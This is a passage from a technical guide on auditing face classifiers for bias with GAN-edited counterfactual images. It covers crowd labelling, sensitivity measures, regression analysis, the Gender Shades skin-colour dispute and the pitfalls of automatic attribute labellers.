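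Specialists may also disagree with one another. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark of errors in image collections, compared crowd workers' answers with the majority vote of experts. The two agreed on 96% of the images when asked whether an image was off-topic or nearly duplicated another, but on only 67% when asked whether an image's existing label was wrong. On the label question, the experts' agreement among themselves was just 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If experts can't agree on an attribute, further ratings will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't give the audit a firm reference value.

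In unusual domains, few people know what to look for, although training can help. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), a study of crowd labels for damage in aerial images, describes an earlier analysis of 50 people who labelled land cover in satellite images. Training made them more accurate, and agreement between them was a strong indicator of reliability. The paper also describes an analysis with 25 annotators, in which a majority vote did better than independent expert review. An auditor may therefore be able to replace a scarce expert with several trained novices, if novices can learn to see the attribute.

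Labelling costs accumulate over repeated audits, even when the attributes are easy to label. The auditor can reuse the labelled images to test another classifier, but a new generator or a different step size requires new ones. Each set of 8,000 images costs $3,840 to label, so a monthly audit with a new set each time would cost about $46,000 a year. Harder tasks, such as face recognition with its 555,000 annotations, need more ratings.

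Nobody can now repeat the 2020 procedure exactly. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), the marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026, and its workers are no longer available through SageMaker Ground Truth either. Other marketplaces remain, and the old price may still be a fair guide. In *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), crowd workers earned $9.85 an hour for labelling images, which would be 0.8 to 1.2 cents per rating at the speed of the 2020 workers.

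### Careless workers and language models

Workers paid a fixed amount per rating earn more by answering faster, and some answer without looking. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) reports this problem among Mechanical Turk workers who labelled the opinions in online posts. Agreement in the first two batches of 1,000 posts was 0.746 and 0.710, below the expected level of about 0.80. The researchers inspected the labels and found several very active workers who answered at random or by a fixed rule. After they removed these workers' labels and had the posts labelled again, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

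The usual entry requirements, an approval rate of at least 98% and 1,000 completed tasks, had not kept these workers out. The researchers explain that many clients accept bad work because they fear bad reviews from the workers. The researchers eventually admitted only people whose earlier labels for the project had proved reliable.

An auditor should be careful about copying this, because removing whoever disagrees most will nearly always raise agreement, even if those people looked carefully and saw the face differently. Questions with a known answer are a fairer test. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three items that told the worker which answer to choose into every bundle of 30 posts, and discarded the worker's labels for that bundle if two of the three were wrong. In an image task, a picture of an obviously bald man could serve the same purpose for hair length.

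Workers can also pass their tasks to a language model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers did so on a summarising task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports an estimate of about a third for 168 workers who did a similar task a few weeks later on Prolific, a marketplace aimed at researchers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen responses they believed came from a language model.

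All of this evidence is about writing tasks, and Veselovsky and colleagues caution that their estimate may not carry over to tasks that language models are less suited to. Choosing one of five levels takes three or four seconds, less time than it takes to paste an image into a chatbot. But a worker who uses a browser agent, software that operates web pages on its own, would not need to paste anything.

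Cheating would also be harder to detect in ratings than in text. The researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues mostly recognised machine-written answers by their style or by unusually fast completion, and a rating on a five-level scale has no writing style. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) therefore compares workers' answers with one another, which works without knowing the correct answers. This can catch simple cheating strategies, but workers who cheat more selectively may go undetected unless the auditor verifies many answers.

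In an audit, such cheating could do more damage than random answers. If workers let a model rate the faces, the audit takes on the model's mistakes about correlated attributes, while the auditor believes the labels came from people. High agreement wouldn't show that they did, since five workers who use the same model will agree closely. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* took precautions that included an explicit ban on AI and a block on known browser agents, but acknowledges that no protocol can rule the practice out entirely.

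### Choosing the raters, the scales and the order

The number of raters per image competes with the number of images. If N images each get K ratings, the variance of the average rating is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{NK}$$

where σ_f is the spread between faces and σ_r is the spread between raters of the same face. With a fixed budget of NK ratings, the second term stays constant and the first shrinks as N grows, which favours many images with one rating each. But the formula leaves out the effect of sorting images into groups. A single rating will often put an image in the wrong group, and this can bias the comparison between groups. The formula also treats every rating as independent, whereas a worker who rates thousands of images brings the same leanings to all of them.

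Research on other kinds of evaluation also favours more raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) examined comparisons between pairs of AI models on seven datasets. It found that, on a fixed budget, using fewer items with more ratings each, as many as 100 per item, could make the results more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that allowing for differences between raters increased the total number of ratings needed for a significant result. One of its datasets concerned toxic language, on which people probably disagree more than they do on hair length.

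For easily visible attributes, five raters is a reasonable default. With a spread of 0.1, going from five raters to nine would reduce the standard error from 0.045 to 0.033 and raise the bill by 80%. Varying the number of raters per image can use the money better. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* started with three annotators per image and added more, up to nine, until at least 70% gave the same answer (60% once there were eight or nine). The first three must therefore all agree, and clear images would cost 60% of what they cost with five raters. The annotators never reached the required agreement on 9,496 images, but in an audit, the auditor would discard many such images anyway.

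Each scale should have a middle level. If workers can only choose between male and female, five people who all find a face slightly feminine will all answer "female", and the face will get the same labels as a clearly feminine one. Adding more levels than people can tell apart only creates disagreement.

A pilot can test the scales and step sizes before the main job. Nine workers making eight judgements on each of 13 images would produce 936 ratings for about $11. *CAS-IQA* had its raters label 200 trial images and started the main work only once the correlations between raters exceeded 0.7. *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties* (2026) compared tasks of 50 and 100 images before choosing a task size. An auditor who moves to a new marketplace should include some images that people have already rated elsewhere, to see whether the new workers judge them the same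 way.

Labelling in stages can also save money. The auditor can start with a thousand random faces, fit the directions, and label more only while the extra labels still change the directions. In the transects, the auditor should label fakeness and the three manipulated attributes first, because those labels determine which images are kept. In the 2020 study, this would have meant collecting four judgements on all 8,000 images and the other four on only the 5,713 that were kept, saving 45,740 ratings, or about $549.

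The auditor should send whole transects to the workers in random order, so that the experiment is smaller but still balanced if the money runs out. Labelling only the transects in which the classifier's answer changes would leave out errors where the answer should have changed but didn't. For example, if people see a man in one image and a woman in the next, and a gender classifier gives the same answer for both, one of its answers is wrong.

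## Computing sensitivity and reading the results

Once the images have labels, the auditor runs the target classifier on all of them to get a score and a decision for each. The hand labels show whether each decision is right. The auditor measures sensitivity separately for the score, the decision and the error, and one measure may be large while another is zero.

### Changes in the score and the decision

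Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, the first version of their study of a smiling classifier, define measures for the score and the decision. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for image x, here the probability that the face is smiling. The signed score sensitivity to an attribute direction d is the average change in score when random latent vectors z move one step along d:

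$$S_f(d) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\right]$$

If adding lipstick raises the score by 0.05 on average, the signed sensitivity to lipstick is +0.05.

The signed sensitivity is an average of the changes in score, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If an edit raises the score by 0.3 for half of the faces and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half, the signed sensitivity is 0. The average of the absolute changes is 0.3. But the absolute average also counts noise. If any small alteration to an image shifts the score up or down by 0.02, the absolute average will be about 0.02 even for an attribute that the classifier ignores. An auditor can report both averages and compare the absolute one with its value for steps of the same length in random latent directions.

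Some of this cancelling occurred in the skin-lightening experiment by Muthukumar and colleagues. With their more realistic lightening method, nearly a quarter of the dark-skinned women's scores moved by more than 0.1. The average change was much smaller, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.071 to −0.003.

For decisions, let y(x) be 1 if the score reaches a threshold c, and 0 otherwise. The classification sensitivity is the share of faces whose decision flips:

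$$S_y(d) = P\left[y(G(z+d)) \neq y(G(z))\right]$$

Denton and colleagues also split the flips by direction:

$$S_y^{0\to1}(d) = P\left[y(G(z+d)) = 1 \mid y(G(z)) = 0\right]$$

$$S_y^{1\to0}(d) = P\left[y(G(z+d)) = 0 \mid y(G(z)) = 1\right]$$

The two rates have different denominators. The first is a share of the faces that started as "not smiling", and the second a share of those that started as "smiling". If a proportion p started as "smiling", the total share of flips is

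$$S_y = p\,S_y^{1\to0} + (1-p)\,S_y^{0\to1}$$

and subtracting the first term from the second, instead of adding them, gives the net change in the share of faces classified as smiling. Flips of 10% in each direction with p = ½ therefore mean that 10% of the decisions changed while the share of smiles stayed the same.

All of these values depend on the length of the step. Denton and colleagues found that the average score changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved, so doubling the step would about double the score sensitivity. One unit of the lipstick direction may turn bare lips bright red, while one unit of the age direction removes a few years. Ranking attributes by sensitivity per unit then partly ranks how visible the edits are. With hand labels, the auditor can divide the change in score by the change in the rating. If two edits each raise the score by 0.08, but people rate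 the first change at 0.4 of the scale and the second at 0.2, the classifier is twice as sensitive to the second attribute. (The score that Luo and colleagues use is different again, because they optimise the edit first and then normalise the result.)

### Thresholds and distance from the boundary

A decision flips only if the change moves the score across the threshold. With c = 0.5, a fall of 0.1 flips the decision for a face that started at 0.55 but not for one that started at 0.95. The flip rate therefore depends both on how strongly the classifier responds and on how many test faces start near the threshold. Two auditors could get very different rates for the same classifier because one used mostly clear cases and the other mostly borderline ones.

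Scores near 0 or 1 can also hide a classifier's sensitivity. A typical classifier computes the log odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), and then squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. Lowering the log odds by 1 takes a score of 0.50 down to 0.27, but a score of 0.99 only to 0.97. Muthukumar and colleagues found that IBM's Watson gave almost every dark-skinned woman a score close to 0 or 1, and that lightening the skin of the women it confidently called male left their scores near the same end. Watson may have ignored skin colour, or responded to it too weakly to move those scores noticeably. Converting scores to log odds removes the squeezing, provided that the service doesn't round them to 0 or 1.

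The threshold also affects which group has more errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues charted the errors of their gender classifiers at a threshold of 0.5, where most errors were on women, and at 0.8, which minimised total errors. Moving the threshold reduces errors on one gender and increases them on the other, so a gender gap depends partly on the threshold. An auditor should use the same threshold as the deployed classifier and check whether the finding holds at a different one.

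### Changes in the error rate

Hand labels allow the auditor to count errors. Let the error of an image be 1 if the decision disagrees with the human label and 0 if it agrees. The difference in error rate for attribute j is

$$E_j^1 - E_j^0$$

where the first term is the average error over images with the attribute and the second is the average over images without it. If the classifier errs on 12% of short-haired faces and 7% of long-haired ones, the difference for short hair is five percentage points. In a perfectly controlled experiment, this difference estimates the average treatment effect, meaning the average change in error when the attribute changes and everything else stays the same.

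This measure can also hide a dependence. If longer hair pushes a gender classifier towards "female", lengthening the hair will correct some errors on women and cause new ones on men. If it corrects ten errors and causes ten among 100 faces, the difference in error rate is zero even though 20% of the decisions changed. Calculating the difference separately for faces that people see as men and as women avoids this problem.

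The generated images are never perfectly matched, so the two groups will also differ in other attributes. Balakrishnan and colleagues adjust for this with a regression that predicts the error of image i from all of its labelled attributes:

$$e^i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j^i + \epsilon^i$$

Here each x is 1 if the image has a particular attribute value and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is noise. The coefficient β for short hair estimates how much short hair changes the error when all the other labelled attributes are equal. Balakrishnan and colleagues give three conditions for reading it as a causal effect:

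1. A linear model fits reasonably well. Effects then add up, so that short hair matters equally for men and women unless the model has a term for the combination.
2. The model includes every relevant attribute. An unlabelled one, such as earrings, is a hidden confounder.
3. The model leaves out any attribute that the one under study influences. If making a face more feminine also adds makeup, holding makeup constant removes part of the effect of gender.

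The second and third conditions can conflict. Makeup should be included in the regression if it only happens to accompany femininity in the generated faces, but left out if it is part of what makes them look feminine. An auditor can't tell which is true from the images alone, but could run the regression with and without makeup and see how much the result changes.

Because an error is either 0 or 1, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, in which the attributes add to the log odds of an error. An increase of 0.7 in the log odds doubles the odds. This raises a 2% error rate to about 4%, but a 20% error rate to about 33%, so the same coefficient can describe a small or a large change in the number of mistakes.

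They gave each level of an attribute its own variable, including one for short hair and another for long hair, and added an L2 penalty on large coefficients. The penalty makes the two coefficients in such a pair equal and opposite. The effect of switching from long to short hair is the short-hair coefficient minus the long-hair one, or twice the short-hair coefficient. Coefficients of +0.35 for short hair and −0.35 for long hair would therefore mean that this switch doubles the odds of an error.

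### Uncertainty when images share a starting face

The eight images in a transect come from one starting point in latent space. If the face at that point has an unusual jaw that confuses the classifier, all eight may be misclassified for the same reason. For some questions, 8,000 images from 1,000 transects therefore provide less information than 8,000 unrelated images would.

The effect on the uncertainty depends on what the auditor is estimating. Suppose the errors of any two images in a transect have correlation ρ. Compared with a calculation that treats the images as independent, the true standard error of the overall error rate is larger by a factor of

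$$\sqrt{1 + 7\rho}$$

For an attribute that four of the eight images have and four lack, such as short hair, the true standard error of the difference is smaller, by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

because whatever the eight images share cancels in the subtraction. With ρ = 0.3 the factors are 1.76 and 0.84. An auditor who ignores the grouping would thus be too confident about the overall error rate and not confident enough about the effect of hair. Attributes that differ mainly between transects, as age probably does, behave more like the overall rate.

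A bootstrap handles both cases if it resamples whole transects. The auditor draws 1,000 transects at random, with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats this many times to estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the results. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran 1,000 bootstraps for their regression, but do not say whether they resampled images or transects. The confidence intervals on their group error rates use Wilson's formula, which assumes independent images.

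With 40 attributes and a 5% significance level, about two would appear significant even if the classifier ignored all of them. An auditor who tests many attributes should therefore confirm the strongest effects on a new set of transects.

### The smiling classifier

Denton and colleagues applied the score and decision measures to a smile classifier they had trained on CelebA. It was 89.3% accurate, with errors on 14.4% of unsmiling faces and 6.9% of smiling ones. They used a progressive GAN, an older design than StyleGAN, to generate 128 × 128 pixel faces from random vectors with 128 coordinates. They then moved these vectors one unit in each direction for a large set of CelebA attributes, using a threshold of 0.5.

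They chose not to manipulate CelebA's "Male" attribute because, they argued, it treats gender as binary and visually obvious, and editing it would change a set of features that people conventionally read as gender signals. They recommended changing mostly objective characteristics instead, such as facial hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues did manipulate perceived gender.

The next table gives the flip rates for six attributes alongside the same classifier's errors on CelebA photographs with and without each attribute. A false smile is an unsmiling face classified as smiling, and a missed smile is the reverse.

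| Attribute added | Flips from smiling to not smiling | Flips from not smiling to smiling | False smiles in photographs, without → with | Missed smiles in photographs, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 7.0% | 2.6% | 17.7% → 13.4% | 8.2% → 6.5% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 11.8% | 2.2% | 14.7% → 12.0% | 6.8% → 8.1% |
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% | 14.7% → 10.5% | 6.7% → 13.0% |
| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% | 10.7% → 15.3% | 11.7% → 6.4% |
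| Heavy makeup | 1.6% | 12.4% | 12.3% → 19.0% | 9.8% → 4.1% |
| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% | 12.1% → 17.5% | 11.3% → 4.2% |

Lipstick had the largest effect of the six attributes. If half of the generated faces started as smiling, adding lipstick flipped 9% of all decisions and raised the share classified as smiling by 7.3 percentage points. Facial hair had the opposite effect. In the photographs, attributes that push generated faces towards "smiling" go with more faces wrongly classified as smiling and fewer missed smiles. Youth is the only attribute that doesn't fit this pattern. Young faces have fewer errors of both kinds, perhaps because they are easier to classify.

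This agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because the classifier and the GAN both learned from CelebA, where smiling is correlated with several other attributes. Five of the six attributes are also associated with gender, and the makeup direction sometimes changed beards and hair length. The five results in the table might therefore all reflect the classifier's response to one broad change, from a more masculine to a more feminine face.

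The edits may also have changed the smile itself. Denton and colleagues checked and found that the expression stayed nearly the same along many directions, including youth, makeup and five o'clock shadow. The "high cheekbones" direction altered the mouth considerably, so they discounted that result. If lipstick also makes a neutral mouth look slightly happier to people, a good classifier should make some of the flips to "smiling". Without systematic human ratings of the edited faces, the experiment can't establish how many of the changed decisions were errors.

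Some flips may be noise. When Denton and colleagues generated faces between pairs that the classifier had labelled smiling, the classifier labelled 98% of the new faces smiling too. The result was the same for unsmiling faces. The remaining 2% is only a rough guide to the noise in the attribute edits, but it is a reason to be cautious about the smallest rates in the table. The rates of 12% or more are much harder to explain as noise.

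### The gender classifiers

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 gender classifiers, one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset intended to reduce imbalances like those in CelebA. They sampled men and women equally often during training, so neither classifier could gain by favouring one gender. They tested both classifiers on the 5,335 generated faces left after removals and on their own version of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, the set of parliamentary portraits that Muthukumar and colleagues also approximated.

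On the photographs, both classifiers did significantly worse on dark-skinned women than on any other group. On the transects of generated faces, they still made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on women with longer hair. Changing skin colour while keeping gender and hair length the same had no consistent effect. Error rates on the generated faces were similar to or higher than those on the photographs. The classifiers made some errors on generated faces of men, so the researchers could look for causes of those as well.

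The regression used 17 variables:

| Attribute | Levels | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female, male | 2 |
| Hair length | Short, long | 2 |
| Skin colour | Light, dark | 2 |
| Facial hair | None or light, beard | 2 |
| Makeup | None or light, makeup | 2 |
| Expression | Frowning or serious, neutral, smiling | 3 |
| Age | Four adult levels | 4 |

Balakrishnan and colleagues list the coefficients from largest to smallest: facial hair, gender, hair length, makeup, the levels of age and expression, and the two skin colours. They conclude that facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age have significant effects on error, and that the effect of skin colour is negligible.

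The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others. The experiment deliberately varied only gender, hair length and skin colour. Beards, makeup and expressions varied because the starting faces differed or because an edit changed them by accident, and the generator was set to a single adult age score. For these attributes the regression is an observational study of generated faces, so something else may explain the pattern. The evidence is therefore weaker for the largest coefficients, those for facial hair, than for the near-zero coefficients for skin colour, which the experiment varied directly.

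The regression also has no terms for combinations of attributes, and Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are not independent. For example, hair length made little difference to errors on men. They suggest this is probably because the generator often added a beard along with longer hair, which would help the classifier recognise a man while the hair misled it. A single hair coefficient averages over men and women, so it can't show that the effect was small for men.

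Age interacted with gender too. Errors were lowest for young to middle-aged adults, and the gap between men and women was fairly steady among adults but different for children, teenagers and seniors. The CelebA classifier often labelled baby boys as female. The regression doesn't show most of this because it excluded children and teenagers.

### The dispute over skin colour

Buolamwini and Gebru assembled the parliamentary photographs for *Gender Shades* (2018) to test gender classifiers on a set balanced by gender and skin type. They tested commercial systems from Microsoft, Face++ and IBM, according to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020). *Gender Shades* reports error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, while no system's rate exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

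Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the different result on their transects to the correlation between hair length and skin colour in the photographs. Because of this correlation, a classifier that treats short hair as a sign of a man will make more mistakes on dark-skinned women, even if it ignores skin colour. If this explanation is right, adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data would correct the problem more directly than adding more dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend this, as well as adding more children, teenagers and possibly seniors.

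The lightening experiment by Muthukumar and colleagues supports the skin-colour part of this reading. It used real photographs and a commercial system, without a GAN, and very few decisions changed. Darkening the skin of light-skinned women had even less effect. One method caused none of the 296 women to be misclassified, and the other caused two.

But hair length explains only part of the gap. In the same study, Watson was less accurate on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned women with the same hair length, by 15 percentage points for short hair and 7.5 for long hair. If only 46% of the dark-skinned women had short hair, the share reported for light-skinned women, the overall gap would shrink from 15.4 to about 11 percentage points. If the true share for light-skinned women is closer to 10%, as the study's overall accuracy suggests, matching it would shrink the gap from about 19 to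 8 points. Hair length would explain about 30% of the gap in the first case and a little over half in the second.

These estimates are rough. "Short" covers everything from a shaved head to a bob, so the short-haired women in the two groups may not have had equally short hair. Also, if only 10% of the light-skinned women had short hair, there would be about 30 of them, and Watson's 10% error rate on them would be about three mistakes.

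The cropping experiment also suggests that something besides hair contributes to the unequal errors. Even without hair in the picture, a classifier built on Watson's features was about 80% accurate for light-skinned women and 66% for dark-skinned women. A version with more modern features was more than 95% accurate for the first group and about 80% for the second. Muthukumar and colleagues then used a substitute network to find which parts of a face were enough to produce its answer. They concluded that differences in the structure of lips, eyes and cheeks could explain the unequal errors, and that makeup on the lips and eyes strongly indicated a woman.

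Lightening the photographs and moving along the orthogonalised skin direction are both meant to change skin colour without changing the shape of the face. Neither edit would reveal whether a classifier has trouble with facial features that are more common among women of African descent. Muthukumar and colleagues note that the dark-skinned people in the photographs are predominantly of African descent, and that Buolamwini called for research into characteristics beyond skin type.

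Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their own classifiers, not the commercial ones, which limits what the transects can show about Microsoft, Face++ or IBM. But this doesn't explain why the two test sets gave different results, because the same two ResNet-50 models did badly on dark-skinned women in the photographs and showed no consistent effect of skin colour on the transects. The different results must come from the difference between the photographs and the generated faces.

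One such difference is the range of faces the generator can make. StyleGAN2 tends to produce Caucasian-looking faces, so moving along the skin direction may give a dark-skinned face with features common in the training photographs. Such a face may be easier to classify than the faces of many real dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they have no tool for determining which combinations of features a generator can't produce. Their hair edits may also have left out very closely cropped hair.

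Within that range of faces, the experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect of skin colour. If the classifiers erred on 10% of the images and half had dark skin, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rate would be about ±1.6 percentage points, assuming independent images. A five-point effect across all the faces would have been obvious, but an effect confined to a smaller group, such as short-haired women, would have been harder to detect.

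Much of the dispute also comes from treating two questions as one. *Gender Shades* measured how often the systems failed for dark-skinned women photographed with their own hair and features. The transects test whether changing only a generated face's skin colour changes the error. A company deciding whether to release a classifier needs the error rate from the photographs, because dark-skinned women bear the higher rate whichever feature causes it. An engineer deciding what to change in the classifier needs the transect result, or something like it.

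### Later evidence

Nobody can now settle the matter on the commercial systems that *Gender Shades* tested, because the companies have since updated them. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini found that the updated products had substantially smaller gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. This improvement isn't evidence for either reading, because a company that added photographs of dark-skinned women to its training data would probably also have added short-haired women and a greater variety of facial structures.

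*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) studies a different task but points to similar causes. It traces the lower accuracy for women to hairstyles, makeup and face shape. It also cites the transect experiment and describes hairstyle as one of the main issues in both gender classification and face recognition. Hair is the only one of these three causes that the transects manipulated directly.

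The null result for skin colour doesn't hold for every classifier. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) used generated counterfactual faces to test a classifier trained on CelebA to predict whether a face is attractive. Pale skin contributed most to the answer "attractive", and baldness contributed most to the opposite answer. Simpler transformations of the images failed to detect the skin-colour bias. This experiment used a different method of generating faces.

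Labelling is also a problem for more recent audits. *CounterFace* (2024), a synthetic dataset for testing face recognition systems, includes a trial in which Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o judged which of two faces had lighter skin, or whether there was no significant difference. For each of eight demographic groups, the models labelled 15 pairs, and between 5 and 15 of the answers matched the human labels, depending on the model and the group. Because the labels were less accurate for some groups than for others, an audit that relied on them could find a false effect of skin colour or miss a real one.

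## Replacing hand labels with automatic attribute labels

An automatic label is an attribute value assigned by another model, the labeller, instead of a person. The main attraction of automatic labels is that they are cheap. In *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, Lu and Zhong (2024) used a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and answers in words. They estimated that a rented processor could produce 40,000 yes-or-no labels for about $4. At that rate, eight labels on each of 8,000 images would cost about $7, compared with $3,840 for five human ratings of each.

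An automatic labeller can replace people in either of the audit's two rounds of labelling, first on random faces and then on edited images. In the first round, its random mistakes mostly average out over many faces, but its systematic mistakes don't. If it tends to call faces with makeup female, the resulting gender direction will add makeup, however many faces it labels. People who label the edited images can still catch this, but no later step checks the labels from the second round.

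### A face recognition audit with automatic directions

In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan automated the first round of labelling and used people for the second. They drew 100,000 random faces from EG3D, a GAN that models the head in 3D and so controls its pose directly. A public classifier from the FairFace project labelled each face's gender and race, and other pretrained models labelled age and expression. They then fitted SVMs for gender and for three racial groups (White, Black and East Asian), and linear regressions for age and expression.

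Balakrishnan and Perona's team used hand labels for this step in their 2020 study of gender classifiers. At the 2020 rate, five human ratings of four attributes on 100,000 faces would have cost $24,000.

The team also used pretrained models to set the step length for age and expression. They moved each face along the direction until a model's score reached a fixed value, and took half that distance as the step. They turned the heads with EG3D itself and changed the lighting with a separate network.

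To check the directions, the team then made six versions of each of 1,000 random faces, one for every combination of gender and race. One human annotator judged whether the versions looked realistic and matched the intended gender and race, and kept 300 of the 1,000 sets. From these, an algorithm picked the 100 sets with the most varied face shapes. The team then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of these 600 faces to make 17 images of each, or 10,200 in all.

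A face recognition system can wrongly reject two pictures of the same person (a false non-match) or wrongly accept pictures of two different people (a false match). To count both errors, the team formed 12,000 pairs meant to show one person and 36,000 pairs meant to show two people of the same gender and race. Nine people rated each pair on a five-level scale from "likely same" to "likely different", for a total of 432,000 ratings.

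Another 123,000 ratings described single images by skin type, gender, expression, age and how fake the image looked. Each judgement combined nine ratings, so there were about 13,700 judgements for 10,200 images, too few for most images to have been rated on all five attributes. The ratings the team collected agreed well with the intended changes.

Each pair received nine ratings on a scale from 0 (same person) to 1 (different people). The team dropped the two highest and two lowest, averaged the other five, and counted the pair as the same person if the average was 0.3 or less. The median standard deviation of a pair's nine ratings was about 0.3, three times the typical figure for facial attributes in the 2020 study. Labels for pairs near the cutoff are therefore uncertain, but cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.4 gave the same overall trends.

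The team tested three research models and excluded pairs containing a face that looked too fake. All three models had their lowest errors on White men and women, although the pattern varied with the attribute:

- **Pose:** all three models showed large differences between racial groups, and one did much worse on Black women.
- **Expression:** all three did best on White men.
- **Age:** all three did worst on Black men.
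- **Lighting:** results were fairly even, except that one model did worse on Black and East Asian women.

Differences between men and women were less consistent. The models also confused two people far more easily when they shared a gender and racial group. A test set that pairs people from different groups would therefore make a model look better at avoiding false matches.

People recognise faces from their own demographic group more easily, but Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their annotators came from different regions. Annotators may also have matched faces by their hairstyles, which stay nearly identical when images come from one starting face. The team repeated the analysis with the hair removed and found similar trends.

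Automating the second round would have been much harder to justify. An automatic labeller that decides whether two pictures show the same person is a face recognition model, so it may make the same mistakes as the models under test.

### How a labeller's mistakes change the result

Random mistakes about an attribute do the least harm. Suppose a gender classifier misclassifies 15% of short-haired faces and 5% of long-haired ones. Half of the images show short hair, and the labeller gets hair length wrong on a random 10% of each group. The error rate is then 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 5% = 14% for images labelled short-haired and 6% for those labelled long-haired, so the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.

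The loss is greater for rare attributes. If only 10% of the faces have beards, a labeller with the same 10% error rate will put as many beardless faces as bearded ones into the "beard" group. A 10-point gap between the groups then shrinks to 4.9 points. Transects balance the attributes that the auditor changes deliberately, but not beards or earrings that appear by accident. Random mislabelling can hide an effect but doesn't tend to create one, so it casts more doubt on a null result than on a positive one.

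Mistakes about the correct answer can do more damage, because the auditor counts an error whenever the target classifier and the labeller disagree. Suppose a gender classifier errs on 100 of 1,000 images and the labeller gets 60 wrong. If those 60 are among the classifier's 100, both models give the same wrong answer on them, and only the other 40 count as errors. The measured error rate is 4% instead of 10%. If the labeller's 60 mistakes are on different images, the auditor counts 160 errors, or 16%. In general, for a two-way decision,

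$$e_{\text{measured}} = e_{\text{target}} + e_{\text{labeller}} - 2s$$

where s is the share of images that both get wrong. The measured rate is correct only when exactly half of the labeller's mistakes coincide with the classifier's.

Such mistakes can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the 1,000 images above all show short hair, and the labeller makes only shared mistakes on them. On long-haired faces, the classifier errs 5% of the time and the labeller is always right. The auditor would measure error rates of 4% for short hair and 5% for long hair, although the classifier's true error rate for short hair is 10%, twice the rate for long hair.

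The labeller in this example is 94% accurate on the short-haired faces. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that agreement at a rate r still permits a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. Here that is six percentage points, the difference between the true 10% and the measured 4% or 16%.

The labeller and the classifiers being tested could realistically make the same mistakes. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers tend to resemble one another, and that the better of two classifiers is usually right wherever the worse one is. A labeller can then rank classifiers better than itself in reverse order. If the labeller errs on 100 images, classifier A errs on 60 of them and classifier B on 20, and neither errs elsewhere, A will appear to make 40 errors and B 80, although B is better.

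Models from different developers can also share mistakes. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six examples in which three independently trained vision-language models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. The researchers chose these examples because the models shared the error, so they don't indicate how often such errors occur.

A shared cue could produce the same problem in medical images. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious patch of skin with blue or purple ink before a biopsy. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that purple dots influenced how one vision-language model judged malignancy. If the target classifier also relied on ink, the two models could agree that a harmless, marked patch is malignant.

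An auditor might save labour by having people check only the images on which the classifier and the labeller disagree. If the labeller's 60 mistakes are on different images from the classifier's 100 errors, people would check 160 images and find all 100 errors. If the labeller's mistakes are on images the classifier also got wrong, people would check 40 images, find that the classifier was wrong on all of them, and miss the other 60 errors.

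### How accurate the labellers are

Lu and Zhong compared labels from their labeller, LLaVA-NeXT, with the existing human labels for 40 attributes on 1,000 CelebA photographs. The labels matched 79.5% of the time. Two reviewers then re-examined the labels that differed.

| Attribute | Model agreed with the CelebA label | Disagreements in which the reviewers sided with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.6% | 8 of 14 |
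| Eyeglasses | 97.0% | 2 of 30 |
| No beard | 91.9% | 22 of 81 |
| Lipstick | 90.6% | 61 of 94 |
| Smiling | 88.1% | 87 of 119 |
| Earrings | 85.0% | 90 of 150 |
| Heavy makeup | 78.2% | 84 of 218 |
| Pale skin | 22.6% | 406 of 774 |

When the model and the existing human labels disagreed, the human labels were often wrong, as with smiling and lipstick. For pale skin, the model's labels differed from more than three quarters of the human labels, and the reviewers were almost evenly split. The model may have counted ordinary light skin as pale, but the split suggests that people do not agree on what counts as pale either. The study did not test hair length because CelebA has no label for it.

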